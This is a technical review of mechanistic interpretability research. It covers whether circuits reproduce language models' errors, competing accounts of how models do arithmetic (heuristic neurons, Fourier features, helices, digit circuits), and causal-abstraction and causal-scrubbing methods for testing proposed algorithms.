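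On IOI, the possible answers are the two names in the sentence. GPT-2 small chose the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, the four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The manual circuit of 26 heads, which has a faithfulness of 0.956, reproduced 15.2% of the errors and gave the right answer on the rest. Choosing a name at random would have matched about half of the errors.

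The manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of cases overall, but the model makes so few errors that this figure hides disagreement on them. The table shows how agreement on errors varies with the ablation method.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge pruning | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

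The manual circuit's higher figure under resample ablation partly reflects worse overall performance, since its agreement on correct answers falls from 99.5% to 91.2%.

The three automated searches aimed to match the model's whole output distribution, so their objectives did not favor the correct answer over the model's own. One reason their circuits still missed the model's errors may be that the model got only about 1% of the search prompts wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in an ACDC search, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. Rarity does not fully explain the problem, though. Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the search examples wrong on a set of multiple-choice science questions, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its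 wrong ones.

Circuits don't always reproduce a model's correct answers more often than its errors. In the docstring task, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation. The gap between the two rates can also shrink because a circuit reproduces fewer correct answers. For the manual docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

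### Close calls

Models may make most of their mistakes when two answers have nearly equal logits. If the wrong answer's logit is only 0.2 higher than the right answer's, a slight difference between the circuit and the model can reverse their order. A fair comparison therefore matches errors with correct answers that had an equally small lead. Zhang and colleagues paired each error, where possible, with a prompt that the model answered correctly and whose margin between the top two answers was within 0.1 logits of the error's.

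This removed some of the gaps. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of all the model's correct answers, 46.7% of the matched correct answers, and 54.9% of the model's errors. That circuit reproduces the model's answers poorly on close calls in general, and no worse when the model is wrong. Gemma's circuits for the easier questions still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at some sizes.

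On IOI, all the gaps remained after matching. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the matched errors. Small margins therefore can't explain why the circuit misses so many of the model's errors. EAP-IG's gap under resample ablation fell from 46 points to 22, so small margins seem to account for about half of it.

### Restoring the missing heads

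To find out what the manual IOI circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. They added 63 and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the prompts the model got wrong, and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the rest. The larger circuit therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

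Adding heads at random, in the same numbers and arrangement, gave an error agreement of 17% to 41%. Raising the logit of the repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, reproduced only 20.4% of the errors for the same loss in correct answers. The circuit's added heads evidently carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong. But with them, the circuit keeps more than three times as many head outputs on an average prompt. On a further 5,200 prompts, the loss in correct agreement was 0.85 points, about twice as large as before.

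Much of the missing information concerned the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers Courtney. Some of the added heads carry information about "bone", which alters the signal from the heads that normally stop the name movers from copying the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only this information with what the heads would have carried for "snack", the larger circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they inserted the signal altered by the original object into the original circuit, that circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the prompts. So the original heads can produce the wrong answer, but only with inputs that the published circuit leaves out.

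### The evidence on subtraction

Zhang and colleagues included one arithmetic task, subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the prompts from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and circuits from EAP-IG. The possible answers were the whole numbers from 0 to 99. The model got 944 of the 1,000 test prompts right and 56 wrong. The circuits were almost perfect by the usual measures, with a circuit performance ratio of 0.9954 and a circuit-model distance of 0.0036.

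Those scores are averages over all prompts, and the model gets 94.4% of the prompts right, so they are weak evidence about the errors. A separate score for the errors is also imprecise because there are only 56. If a circuit reproduced half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%. Matching on margin left only 20 errors, too few to tell whether close calls explain a gap. The researchers left out addition because the model made only seven errors on the test prompts, so each would have counted for 14 percentage points. Researchers could run a better test by setting aside some of the 849 subtraction errors in the benchmark's training prompts.

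Arithmetic errors also need a more detailed score than IOI errors do. If the model answers 47 to "84 - 27 =", a circuit that answers 57 has corrected the mistake, and one that answers 56 has made a different mistake. Both answers count as disagreement with the model. To separate the two cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend also reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on these prompts.

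### Must a faithful account include the errors?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit must reproduce the model's mistakes. A circuit is supposed to explain what the model does, including when it is wrong. If the model wrongly answers 47 and the circuit correctly answers 57, the circuit has left out whatever decided the model's answer, so it can't help anyone find out why the model failed.

A circuit may be meant to explain only the model's successes. Mueller and colleagues accept this as one of the two valid aims of a faithfulness test. Arad and colleagues suggest using the circuit performance ratio for this aim, and the circuit-model distance for explaining the full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues built their arithmetic circuits from correct prompts only, so a failure to reproduce the model's errors would not conflict with their aim.

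*Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, attributes errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. If arithmetic works the same way, a circuit could describe the sound mechanism correctly but give the right answer where the model gives a wrong one.

Limiting the claim to prompts the model gets right is a good defence of a claim about sufficiency, as long as the paper states the restriction. A set of heads and MLPs can be enough to produce the model's correct answers whatever happens on the other prompts. But we can't know in advance which prompts the model will get right, so a circuit for successes alone doesn't predict the model's answer to a new sum. Success and failure also don't always have separate mechanisms. In the IOI results, the same heads produced both.

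The reply doesn't work for a claim that the model uses a particular algorithm, because any working method would give the same correct answers. Mistakes are more informative. A model that subtracts column by column and forgets to borrow should tend to be wrong by 10, while one that adds up rough estimates should often be wrong by 1 or 2. An account of the algorithm that doesn't predict these errors leaves out some of the best evidence available.

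It is still unreasonable to expect a circuit to reproduce every error, because any simplified account will get some close calls wrong. Agreement on errors is better judged against agreement on correct answers with the same margin than against 100%. Reproducing errors is also not enough to show that a circuit has the right mechanism. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions, Zhang and colleagues raised a circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% just by adding a fitted constant to the logit of each answer option. The constants made the circuit's answers more like the model's without adding any of the model's computation.

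## Rival accounts of what the components compute

A circuit can be faithful whatever method its parts use to compute the answer. In most of the models above, the MLPs in the second half of the network do much of this computation at the last position, but researchers disagree about how. The MLPs may apply many separate rules of thumb, rotate numbers around circles, compute the answer's rough size and last digit in parallel, or handle each digit with its own group of neurons.

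### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues argue that Llama 3 8B subtracts by combining many simple heuristics rather than following a general procedure. In their account, many neurons each fire on a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it. On "226 - 68 =", a neuron in layer 24 fires because the result is between 150 and 180. Other neurons may fire because 226 is even or because the result ends in 8.

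An invented example shows how such weak signals could add up. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, and another adds 1 for every number from 130 to 160. A third adds 1 for even numbers, and a fourth adds 1 for numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each neuron raises the logits of many numbers, but the logit of 158 rises the most, by 4, because only 158 fits all four patterns. The logits of 148 and 168 rise by 3, and that of 157 rises by 2.

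To label real neurons, Nikankin and colleagues first looked at activations and drew up a list of patterns, including ranges, remainders, particular digits (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place) and equal operands. They then compared each neuron with each pattern. If *k* prompts fit a pattern, they took the *k* prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted how many fit it. The neuron matched the pattern if at least 60% did. For example, operands from 0 to 300 give 45,451 subtractions without a negative result, and 4,216 of these have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron matches this range if at least 2,530 of the 4,216 prompts on which it is most active have a result within it.

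The researchers ranked prompts slightly differently for two kinds of heuristic. In a direct heuristic, the neuron's activation depends on both operands, and its value vector raises the logits of the matching results. For these, they ranked prompts by the activation multiplied by the logit that the value vector gives to the right answer. In an indirect heuristic, the activation depends on one operand, such as whether the first number is even. The value vector often carries information for later layers rather than an answer, so they ranked prompts by activation alone.

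They applied this to the 200 most important neurons in each of the upper 16 layers, which together are enough for high faithfulness. Of these 3,200 neurons per operation, 91% matched at least one pattern. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

The 0.6 threshold, which the researchers chose by manually estimating false matches, is much stricter for some patterns than for others. A neuron with no preference would overlap with the 150–180 range by about 9%, but with "the first number is even" by about 50%. An overlap of 60% is therefore strong evidence of tuning to the range but weak evidence of tuning to an even first number. The 91% would be easier to interpret alongside the match rate for shuffled activations.

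Two ablation experiments give better evidence that the labels mean something. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. They tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it had answered correctly. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and by less on the others. They give two reasons why accuracy did not fall further: some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their pattern, and other heuristics also support the answer to every prompt.

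In the second experiment, they started from a prompt, worked out which heuristics it fits, and ablated the neurons that matched those heuristics best. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that the prompt does not fit. The labels therefore help predict which neurons matter for a given sum.

The heuristics are less useful for predicting which sums the model gets wrong. In a comparison of 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the incorrectly answered prompts had more heuristic neurons on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected that wrong answers might come from having too few heuristics. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was only slightly lower on the prompts the model got wrong.

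### Fourier features

A different line of work describes the same kind of computation in terms of waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on additions with operands up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly. They applied the logit lens to each layer's output on "Put together 15 and 93". Some layers favoured all numbers near the answer, 108, while others favoured all numbers with the same remainder as 108 on division by some number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers.

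Zhou and colleagues separated these two effects by treating the logits of the numbers from 0 upwards as a curve and splitting it into sine and cosine waves, a method called Fourier analysis. A wave with a period of 2 can peak at every even number, and one with a period of 10 at every number that ends in 8. A wave with a period of several hundred has one broad peak, which only has to be near 108. Apart from such long waves, the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In this example, the five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to pick out 108.

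The researchers also found that performance did not change when they filtered the long waves out of the attention outputs, or the short waves out of the MLP outputs. They conclude that the model's MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and its attention layers mainly supply the remainders. This split may be specific to GPT-2 XL, since attention does little of the calculating in the Llama models.

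### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for similar waves in three models without any extra training: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that the residual stream at the position of a number *a* is approximately

$$h_a=C\,B(a)^T,\qquad B(a)=\left[a,\;\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\;\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\;\dots,\;\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\;\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. *C* is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression, and it determines the directions in the stream along which the nine values in *B(a)* lie. With a single period, the formula describes a helix: as *a* grows, the point goes round a circle and also moves along a straight line. With four periods, there are four circles and one shared line.

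On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as one would turn the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The circle with period 100 would nearly be enough on its own, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 2, those neighbours are on the opposite side from 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested what would happen without circles by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's number representations. The fit was almost perfect ($R^2=0.997$), but adding positions along the line gave the correct answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while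 GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

The model does not store the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines. To add the angles α and β of the two numbers, it could use the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a matching one for the sine. On the circle with period 10, the cosine and sine are about −0.81 and −0.59 for 36, and 0.81 and −0.59 for 59. The formula gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1, which is the cosine of 180°. This step multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. Adding vectors in the residual stream can't do that, so some nonlinear component has to.

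### How much the helix explains

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-J adding two numbers below 100. To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced the residual stream at that number's position with a substitute. They then measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table shows the largest effect at any layer.

| What they inserted | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
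|---|---|---|
| The actual residual stream | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

Principal components are a demanding comparison because they are the directions along which the data vary most. The helix did better than the same number of principal components but left 14% of the effect unexplained. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect. On multiplication by 1.5, the original helix recovered only 66%, less than the principal components did, so the number representations seem to have further structure that other tasks use.

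Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helices through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move them to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs from layer 19 on turn that helix into logits. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for *a + b* reproduced the effect of the last position's residual stream better than 27 principal components did.

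They also described single neurons. For each of 4,587 important neurons, about 1% of the total, they fitted the input to its nonlinear function with

$$N(a,b)=\sum_{x}\left[\,p_x\,x+\sum_{T}q_{x,T}\,\cos\frac{2\pi\,(x-s_{x,T})}{T}\right],$$

where *x* stands for *a*, *b* and *a + b* in turn, *T* takes the same four periods, and *p*, *q* and *s* are fitted constants. With these fitted values in place of the real ones and every other neuron at its average, the model kept about 75% of the performance that it had with the real values.

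This formula already contains terms in *a + b*, so a good fit doesn't show how the network obtained the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities like the one above, but say they could not isolate this step. They have good evidence for the representations before and after the addition, but much less for the rotation itself. The evidence is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum accounts for less of the answer. They suggest that this model uses additional methods, perhaps because each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two values, unlike those in GPT-J.

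### Two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the detailed evidence for the two paths that Anthropic reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained 30 million artificial units, called features, to replace the MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often say what each one responds to. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

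For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path approximates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path is exact but covers only the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the middle step to a lookup table, as if the model had memorised the sums of single digits. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

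Researchers tested the exact path by intervening in the real model. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in some ordinary text, including a journal reference in which the model has to predict the year 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The last digit changed as the account predicts, and the rest of the year stayed the same.

The replacement model limits what these results establish. It reproduces the original imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers make up the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why a head attends to one number rather than another. The researchers then group and label the features, and leave many out of the final diagram. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts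 they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They present these cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, which is a weaker claim than that Claude adds most pairs of numbers this way.

### One group of neurons per digit

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that models compute the units, tens and hundreds separately, even when their tokenizer treats a three-digit number as one token. The researchers grouped 1,000 additions by the sum in one digit position. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both have 7 + 1 in the units. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high if its activation varies a lot between groups and little within them. Neurons above a threshold formed the circuit for that digit.

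Researchers tested the circuits by replacing one circuit's activations with those from another sum. The model normally answers 578 to "347 + 231 =". When the units circuit's activations were replaced with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the model answered 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first.

The table shows average results for 200 pairs of additions in Llama 3 8B. The middle columns give changes in probability, in percentage points. The fourth is the probability lost by the original answer minus the probability gained by the intended answer and by other answers that mix digits from the two sums.

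| Circuit replaced | Original answer | Intended answer | Outside all digit mixtures | Prompts that changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | −78.9 | +30.9 | +29.8 | 51% |
| Tens | −57.3 | +22.8 | +26.1 | 33% |
| Hundreds | −77.0 | +45.6 | +24.8 | 68.5% |

The intended answer gained far more probability than any other mixture of digits, so each circuit mainly affects its own digit. But the replacement also moved a lot of probability to answers with digits from neither sum. In the larger Llama 3 70B, only 15% to 33.5% of additions changed as intended.

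The circuits are also very large, together including an average of 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B. Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.4% of the neurons in each late layer to reproduce the answers. The two methods measure different properties, since a high Fisher score shows that a neuron's activation depends on a digit, and many such neurons may have little effect on the answer. The researchers also reported each circuit at the threshold that worked best, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would at a threshold fixed in advance.

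None of these sums involved a carry. In a separate test, the researchers ran the model on 347 + 231 but replaced the units circuit's activations with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the circuit had transmitted the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units circuit therefore seems to supply the digit without the carry, and the experiment does not show which components supply the carry. This leaves the account incomplete for the many ordinary additions that involve one.

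The digit-circuit account may still overlap with the heuristics account. The researchers inspected the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each circuit and layer, and many had patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues described. One neuron in the units circuit responds to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responds to results from 900 to 999. The researchers suggest that heuristic neurons may be pieces of digit circuits, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

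### Whether heuristics and rotation conflict

The heuristics and helix accounts were both tested on GPT-J, but on different sums. Nikankin and colleagues used bare prompts with operands up to 300. GPT-J gets only 23% of these additions right, and they analysed only the correct answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands below 100 and added the instruction "Output ONLY a number", and GPT-J got 80.5% right. They also found that the main direction of variation in GPT-J's number representations jumps at 100. Both papers could therefore be right about their own prompts even if the model handled larger numbers differently.

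The heuristic and Fourier accounts also overlap mathematically. "The result ends in 8" is a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and any such pattern is exactly a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Longer waves can approximate a range such as 150 to 180. One researcher could therefore call a neuron a heuristic for even results while another describes the same activations as a wave with a period of 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

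The accounts differ in some predictions. The helix account, with its four periods, gives no reason to expect a neuron for results divisible by 8, or one that fires when the two operands are equal. Nikankin and colleagues found both for subtraction in Llama 3 8B. Adding a circle with a period of 8 would explain the first but make the helix account less specific. The rotation account predicts that the model represents the sum along a few directions that later layers use to produce the answer, so writing a different sum into those directions should change the answer to match. Neurons that each push the output independently would not need this shared representation.

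*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained linear probes on ordinary additions to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for several periods. They then used the probes' directions to overwrite the sum in layer 18, and the model's answers shifted towards the new sum. The method also worked on questions about months, weekdays and hours, which were not in the probes' training data. But the researchers had to make the inserted signal ten times as strong as the original, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

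### The addition neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons that write the sum. They located the directions that carry the sum after layer 18, then selected the 28 neurons in that layer (0.2% of the total) whose output vectors lie largely along those directions. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on additions with operands up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Zeroing every other neuron in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. This shows that the 28 are nearly sufficient within layer 18 when all the other layers are intact. Most of the lost accuracy was on sums of two large numbers, so the selection may have missed neurons with long periods.

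The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group is active at regular intervals as the sum grows, and its output vectors point along the directions for the same period. To see how the neurons add 18 and 4, the researchers scaled each neuron's output vector by its activation and added up the vectors within each group. In the group with period 10, the total points to the angle for 2, the last digit of 22. The groups with periods of 2, 5 and 20 also point to the angle for 22 on their own circles. These four circles can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, so the model also needs the longer periods.

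The group with period 2 has two neurons. One fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Both would count as heuristics under Nikankin and colleagues' definition, and together they write a Fourier feature. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two neurons on questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if the model had lost the information about whether the sum was odd or even.

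These results make it likely that, in this layer, the heuristics and rotation accounts describe the same mechanism at two levels. Single neurons respond to simple patterns, and their combined output is a set of angles that represents the sum.

They also suggest how the model may carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each Llama neuron multiplies two values, which come from separate sets of weights. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one value that depends mainly on the first quantity and another that depends mainly on the second. In one such neuron, the first value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The trigonometric identity requires products of this kind. On plain additions, however, both values in every neuron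 depended on both numbers, so the match with the identity is less clear for the sums that the other papers studied.

GPT-J's neurons do not multiply two values in this way, so the result does not settle how GPT-J adds. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism.

### Explaining the activations and explaining the answers

Describing when a neuron is active is easier than showing that the description accounts for the model's answers. Suppose a neuron labeled "results from 150 to 180" also promotes 158 slightly more than 157. Ablating the neuron removes both its effect on the whole range and this finer difference, so accuracy would fall by the same amount whether or not the label was complete. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues therefore show that neurons with a certain label matter most for the prompts that fit it, but not that the labels capture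 everything the neurons contribute.

A stricter test replaces the activations with what the description predicts and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this, so their figures of 86% for the helix and 75% for the neurons are more informative than a measure of fit would be. One could test the heuristics in the same way, by giving each neuron one fixed activation on prompts that fit its label and another on all other prompts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features replace the MLPs, but the error terms add back whatever the features miss on each prompt.

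An account of how a model adds should also explain its errors. When GPT-J answers a sum with a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the low answers come from forgotten carries in column addition, which would make the answer 10 too low whenever the units add up to 10 or more. Such sums were not significantly more common among the errors of −10 than among the other errors. They think it more likely that the model represents the sum well enough but makes the mistake when turning it into logits. Its final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. A general tilt towards smaller numbers would explain why the wrong answers are more often too low.

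Errors of this size are evidence against a simple failure to carry, but they do little to distinguish the four accounts. A model could be off by 10 because its range heuristics are too broad, it decodes the circle with period 100 incorrectly, it estimates the size poorly, or its tens circuit is off by one.

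## Testing whether a stated algorithm matches the network

When several algorithms would give the same answers, and even similar mistakes, researchers have to tell them apart by their intermediate steps. A perfectly faithful circuit for adding three numbers could add the first two and then the third, start with the last two, or add all three at once. To tell which it does, researchers must propose which part of the network holds which quantity, and test that claim.

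### Swapping an intermediate value

The most common framework for such tests is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and match every variable with a place in the network, which they call an alignment. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching place in the network.

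One example is a network that computes *a* + *b* + *c*. The proposed algorithm first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*, and the alignment places *S* at a location *L* in the network. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activation at *L*, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activation inserted at *L*. Without the insertion, the answer would be 6. In the algorithm, the insertion changes *S* from 3 to 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12.

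This swap is an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, but with an exact prediction. Ordinary patching shows whether the answer changes, and an interchange intervention also checks that it changes to 12. Other contents of *L* would often give other answers:

| What *L* holds | Answer with *L* from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with *L* from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
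| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 18 |

The swap with (4, 5, 6) can't distinguish *a* + *b* from *b* + *c*, because both give 12. So researchers test many pairs of prompts and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

A network rarely keeps a quantity in one neuron. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for a few directions in the activations instead. If $h_o$ is the activation on the original prompt and $h_c$ the one on the other prompt, the swapped activation is

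$$h=h_o+R\,(R^T h_c-R^T h_o),$$

where the columns of *R* are *k* perpendicular directions. This replaces what lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts *R*, but not the network, until swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which uses the method on the language model Alpaca, accordingly calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment.

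### Scores that are hard to read

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, then searched each layer for 256 directions that held one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three.

Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model can use the first number when it processes the second, but not the third. No partial sum fitted perfectly, though. The model seems to move gradually from separate numbers to the total, and to be at different stages for different prompts.

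The claim that the directions hold the total had a perfect score at every layer, even where the model had not yet added anything. If a swap replaces everything that affects the answer, the model gives the other prompt's answer, whatever the network does afterwards. Pîslar and colleagues call this claim the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps. Its perfect score is less informative than a middling score for *a* + *b*.

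An algorithm that correctly predicts 70% of swaps could be mostly right or completely misleading. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, suggest looking at which swaps fail. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task of the form "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" and found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The swaps worked mainly among prompts where "*p* and *q*" was false. On those prompts the answer equals *r*, so the location evidently tracked *r* rather than the answer. Similarly, a location that held a sum without its carries would appear to hold the full sum on every pair of prompts that had no carry.

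### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing instead swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues derive these swaps from a hypothesis about what information is present at each part of a model. For example, if *L* holds only *a* + *b*, its activations on (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) should be interchangeable, because *a* + *b* is 3 in both. Replacing the first activation with the second should leave the answer at 6. If *L* also supplied *c*, the answer might become 11.

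A location that the network doesn't use would also pass this test. Causal scrubbing therefore also replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from a random prompt. Performance drops if the network uses some of those activations to compute the answer. Unlike an interchange intervention, which changes a variable and tests for a predicted new answer, scrubbing keeps all the variables fixed, changes everything else and tests whether the answer stays the same.

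In its *Causal Scrubbing* series, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that developed the method, also used it to test explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another small model classifies sequences of parentheses.

### An algorithm for modular addition

The best-supported algorithm for any kind of arithmetic comes from a network that does only modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 30 gives 17. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network learned to answer nearly all the others.

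According to Nanda and colleagues, the network's embedding turns each number into an angle, for several frequencies $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The attention heads and the MLP then compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The output matrix gives each candidate answer *c* a logit built from $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when *c* is the right answer. If θ stands for the summed angle, the matrix needs only the cosine and sine of θ for this, because

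$$\cos(\theta-w_kc)=\cos\theta\,\cos(w_kc)+\sin\theta\,\sin(w_kc).$$

The network relies on five frequencies, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For *k* = 14, each step of 1 turns the angle by about 44.6°. The number 100 then lies at 140.2° (cosine −0.77, sine 0.64), and 30 lies at 258.1° (cosine −0.21, sine −0.98). The identities for a sum of angles give

$$\cos:\;(-0.77)(-0.21)-(0.64)(-0.98)\approx 0.79,$$

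$$\sin:\;(0.64)(-0.21)+(-0.77)(-0.98)\approx 0.62.$$

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is also the angle for 17. But the angle for 25 is about 3° away, so this frequency alone hardly separates 17 from 25. The table shows $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for three candidates, and each candidate's total when all frequencies have equal weight.

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
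|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The waves all peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights, then tested it by intervening on the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the formula's values, accuracy did not change, and the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose by only 3%.

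They also removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers. So these frequencies are necessary and sufficient, and the formula predicts what most of the neurons do.

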